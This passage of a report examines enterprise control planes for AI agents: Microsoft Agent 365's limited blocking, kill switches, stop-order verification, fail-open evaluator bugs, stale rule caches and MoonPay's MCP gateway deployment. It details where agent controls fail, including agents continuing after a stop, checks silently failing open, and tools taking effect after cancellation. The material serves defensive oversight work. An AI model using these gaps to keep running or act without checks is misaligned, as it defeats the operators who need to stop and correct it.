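Agent Control starts from functions in an agent's code, while Microsoft's Agent 365 starts from a register of agents. Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents", and it became generally available in May 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by November 2026. That figure shows how widely companies use the register, but not how many of the agents are active or could be stopped by Microsoft's controls.

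What an administrator can do depends on who built the agent and where it runs:

| Agent | What the administrator can see | What the administrator can block |
|---|---|---|
| Built in Copilot Studio or Microsoft 365's agent builder | The agent, its platform and its owner | Its use in Copilot, Outlook, Teams and similar products |
| Built in SharePoint or Foundry | The same | Its availability in Copilot Chat only |
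| Built on a connected outside platform | Its origin, owner and tools, and on some platforms its activity | Whatever the platform allows, and access that depends on its Microsoft identity |
| Running on an employee's Windows computer | Which devices it runs on, for supported agents | Common ways of starting it, on managed devices |

The second row is easy to misread because, according to Microsoft's instructions, blocking a Foundry agent affects only Copilot Chat. An agent that a company has built into its own website would presumably keep running there. Administrators need to know this before they have to block an agent during an incident.

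Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365* describes a device policy that blocks local agents by preventing their programs from running on managed Windows machines. Microsoft (2026) started with OpenClaw and planned to add other agents, including GitHub's Copilot CLI and Claude Code. The policy doesn't cover unmanaged machines.

These controls apply only to whole agents. They can remove the office assistant, but they can't let it email a price list while blocking it from emailing a confidential account. Other Microsoft products connected to Agent 365 offer finer control. For example, Cloud Wars reports that Microsoft's Defender can audit or block malicious instructions that reach local agents through prompt injection.

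### Agents built by others

Agents from other companies enter Microsoft's register in several ways, including through an API that developers can use to register custom agents. According to Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365*, a new version of this API took over in May 2026 and Microsoft began retiring the old one on June 15, so developers had to update any code written for the old version.

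Administrators can also connect an outside platform and copy its agents into the register. Microsoft's guide to this preview feature covers Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce and Databricks. Scheduled copies are planned, but in the version the guide describes, an administrator starts each copy by hand, so the register could be missing agents created since the last copy. The setup for Vertex AI requires permission to list, read and delete agents, which would not let Microsoft evaluate an agent's tool calls or pause it for an hour. According to the guide, administrators can take only the management actions that the outside platform's API supports.

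In November 2026, Microsoft began giving connected agents an identity in Entra, its sign-in service, with support for 11 outside platforms due by the end of December. An administrator can use this identity to revoke an agent's access without locking out the employee it works for. This should be a better emergency control than deletion, because the administrator can reverse it. But revocation affects only services that check the Microsoft identity, and an agent on Amazon's platform may also hold Amazon credentials. Microsoft also says capabilities vary by platform.

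Microsoft lists 23 partners that build support for Agent 365 into their own products, five of them marked "coming soon". The list marks all 23 as "Registered" and "Observable", and has no column for whether an administrator can block individual actions. At least some of the activity records come from the partner's software. For example, Egnyte, a file-storage company, logs its agent's activity to Agent 365, so the record includes only what Egnyte sends.

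Agent 365 therefore gives an administrator much more visibility into outside agents than control over them. Microsoft has also moved towards describing it this way, calling it "the observability platform for AI" in November 2026.

### Emergency stops

An emergency stop has to work even when the agent doesn't cooperate, so it is best placed outside the agent. According to Redpanda's *Control & Govern*, the software company's kill switch cuts an agent off from its model providers, its MCP servers and other agents. Either a person or a policy can trigger it. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* explains that the system evaluates these policies over periods of time and contains the agent at the gateway. Such a policy could catch an agent that has made far too many calls in ten minutes, but some of those calls will already have taken effect.

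Stopping an agent at the gateway also doesn't stop programs already running on the agent's own machine. If the office assistant has started a script there, cutting off its access to the model prevents new tool calls but doesn't end the script.

A record that someone ordered a stop is therefore weak evidence that the agent stopped. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) distinguishes between the decision to stop, the sending of the order, its arrival at an enforcement point, the response there, and the observed effect. Suppose the company sends a stop order to a model gateway, a tool gateway and the assistant's machine. A confirmation from the model gateway doesn't show whether the machine received the order or acted on it. If a confirmation is missing, the order may still have arrived and the reply been lost.

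Abak's document is one researcher's draft and not a standard, but an operator can already apply its main idea by listing every place that must receive the stop and checking each one for continuing activity. *Stop Means Stop* found tools taking effect after cancellation, which is why the check is needed.

### What central checks cost

Agent Control's developers measured a median of 36 milliseconds to evaluate one rule on a laptop, 40 to 46 milliseconds across four built-in kinds of check, and 63 milliseconds for 50 rules at once. They warn against using these figures to plan a real deployment, where the network would add delay.

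Suppose an agent calls 100 marked functions in a task, and the server checks each one before and after it runs:

- total delay: 200 × 40 ms = 8 seconds

If the task also includes 100 model calls of three seconds each, those calls take five minutes, and the checks add less than 3%. A local check that takes one millisecond would add 0.2 seconds in total.

Failures are a bigger concern. Suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of getting no answer, the failures are independent, and the agent fails closed:

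- chance that all 200 checks get an answer: 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%
- chance of at least one refusal: 1 − 0.82 ≈ 18%

A service that answers 99.9% of requests would then interrupt almost a fifth of tasks. Retrying each failed check once would reduce that to about 0.02% of tasks, because both attempts would fail only once in a million checks.

Real failures are rarely independent, however. A crashed server, an expired certificate or a faulty update causes every check to fail until someone fixes it. The same 0.1% might be a single outage of 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If tasks take ten minutes and start evenly through the month, only about one in 800 would run into the outage, far fewer than the 18% expected with independent failures. But every agent in the company would stop at the same time, and an immediate retry would fail as well.

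If the agents fail open instead, they keep working through those 43 minutes without any checks.

### What a local copy trades away

Keeping a local copy of the rules mostly avoids this choice. The agent can continue to evaluate actions with almost no delay while the central server is down, but its rules may be out of date.

By default, Agent Control keeps the previous copy of the rules if a refresh fails, which its documentation calls "fail-open behavior". Old prohibitions still apply, so this is much safer than having no rules. But a prohibition that the compliance team added after the last successful refresh won't apply, and neither will an emergency stop sent as a rule change. An operator could limit the risk by letting old copies expire, for example after a day for read-only tools and after five minutes for outside email.

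A local copy also can't help with a check that needs an outside service, such as a model that classifies text. Agent Control's developers state that "deny" rules fail closed, meaning they block the action if a check hits an error. But according to an issue on the project's tracker, three evaluators that connect to products from Cisco, Galileo and Yelp allowed the action by default when they failed. At least two returned failures as ordinary results, so the server couldn't apply its fail-closed rule.

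The issue describes a related fault in rules that combine checks. A rule might block a message if an online service flags it or if it matches a card-number pattern. If the service failed, the system stopped before trying the pattern, so a fail-open setting could let through a message containing a card number. The proposed fix would give each rule one setting, fail-closed by default, and run the remaining checks after an error. An operator who relies on fail-closed rules should test them by switching off the services those rules use.

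It is also worth testing what happens when the central server is off. For rules that don't trigger, Strands Agents' *Agent Control* recommends checking that the server is running and that someone has attached the rules to the agent. This suggests that an agent can keep working without its checks if either condition isn't met.

### Central or local control

The best argument for central control is that it reduces the number of changes needed. Sheth gives the example of a company with fifty agents from many teams, where one new rule requires fifty separate engineering changes. Even if each team does its part, old and new rules will coexist for weeks, and someone has to track which agents have been updated. Connecting the agents to a control plane takes work at the start, but later rule changes don't.

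One set of records is also more useful than fifty. In the bank example, where an advisory agent passes information to a trading agent, an investigator needs to see both agents' actions in the order they happened. But full records may contain the confidential files the agents have read, so the record store needs at least as much protection as the files. PayPal's gateway leaves out the text of prompts and replies, which makes its records safer but less informative.

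Local control has better access to context. The team that built the office assistant knows which folder holds confidential files and which tools can send data outside. A central team has to be told both, and the decision service receives only what the marked function sends. Local rules also keep working during a network outage.

A central policy store is also an attractive target, because someone who can edit it can weaken the rules for every agent at once. In Agent Control's software kit, the key that identifies an agent to the server is optional, so an operator should make sure authentication is on. A second person should approve important changes.

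These arguments mostly concern different parts of the system, so a company can combine central and local control. It makes sense to keep the rules and records central, evaluate most rules next to the agent, and decide centrally only when a rule depends on other agents, as an information barrier does. A few firm limits, such as a sandbox around the customer files, should stay on each machine, where a central change can't loosen them.

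### Does central control reduce incidents?

*AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, which the Agentic AI Foundation published in September 2026, gives one of the more detailed public accounts of a control plane deployment. It describes the deployment at MoonPay, a payments company with more than 30 million customers. MoonPay wrote it with Speakeasy, which sold MoonPay the control plane and is a member of the foundation.

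MoonPay's security team relied on controls in the web browser. Employees then began connecting AI assistants directly to email, calendars and messaging through MCP. The team had no reliable list of these connections and no record of what agents did through them. After a 30-day trial, MoonPay routed its MCP connections through Speakeasy's gateway, which blocks unapproved servers by default. Speakeasy's product can also detect card data, injected instructions and destructive commands, and can initially just log them.

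MoonPay's deployment has covered more than 200 MCP servers, 5,000 connections and 60,000 agent sessions. Its employees used Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so this is good evidence that a company can quickly bring several vendors' agents under one system. The account doesn't include how many harmful actions the system stopped, how many legitimate ones it blocked, or how many incidents MoonPay had before and after the deployment. Because the detection and response policies are not all in place yet, much of the benefit so far is that the security team knows what the agents are doing.

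No independent study appears to have measured whether central control reduces incidents. Microsoft's 50 million registered agents and MoonPay's 60,000 sessions measure coverage, and both figures come from companies with an interest in the result. Faster rule changes and better records could plausibly prevent some harm, but nobody has shown how much, or compared it with the harm from outages and from bad rules that reach every agent.

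Comparing incident reports from before and after a control plane is deployed could mislead, because a team with new central records will discover incidents it would once have missed. A better test would introduce the control plane to some teams earlier than others and count incidents from a source that doesn't depend on it, such as restored backups or customer complaints.
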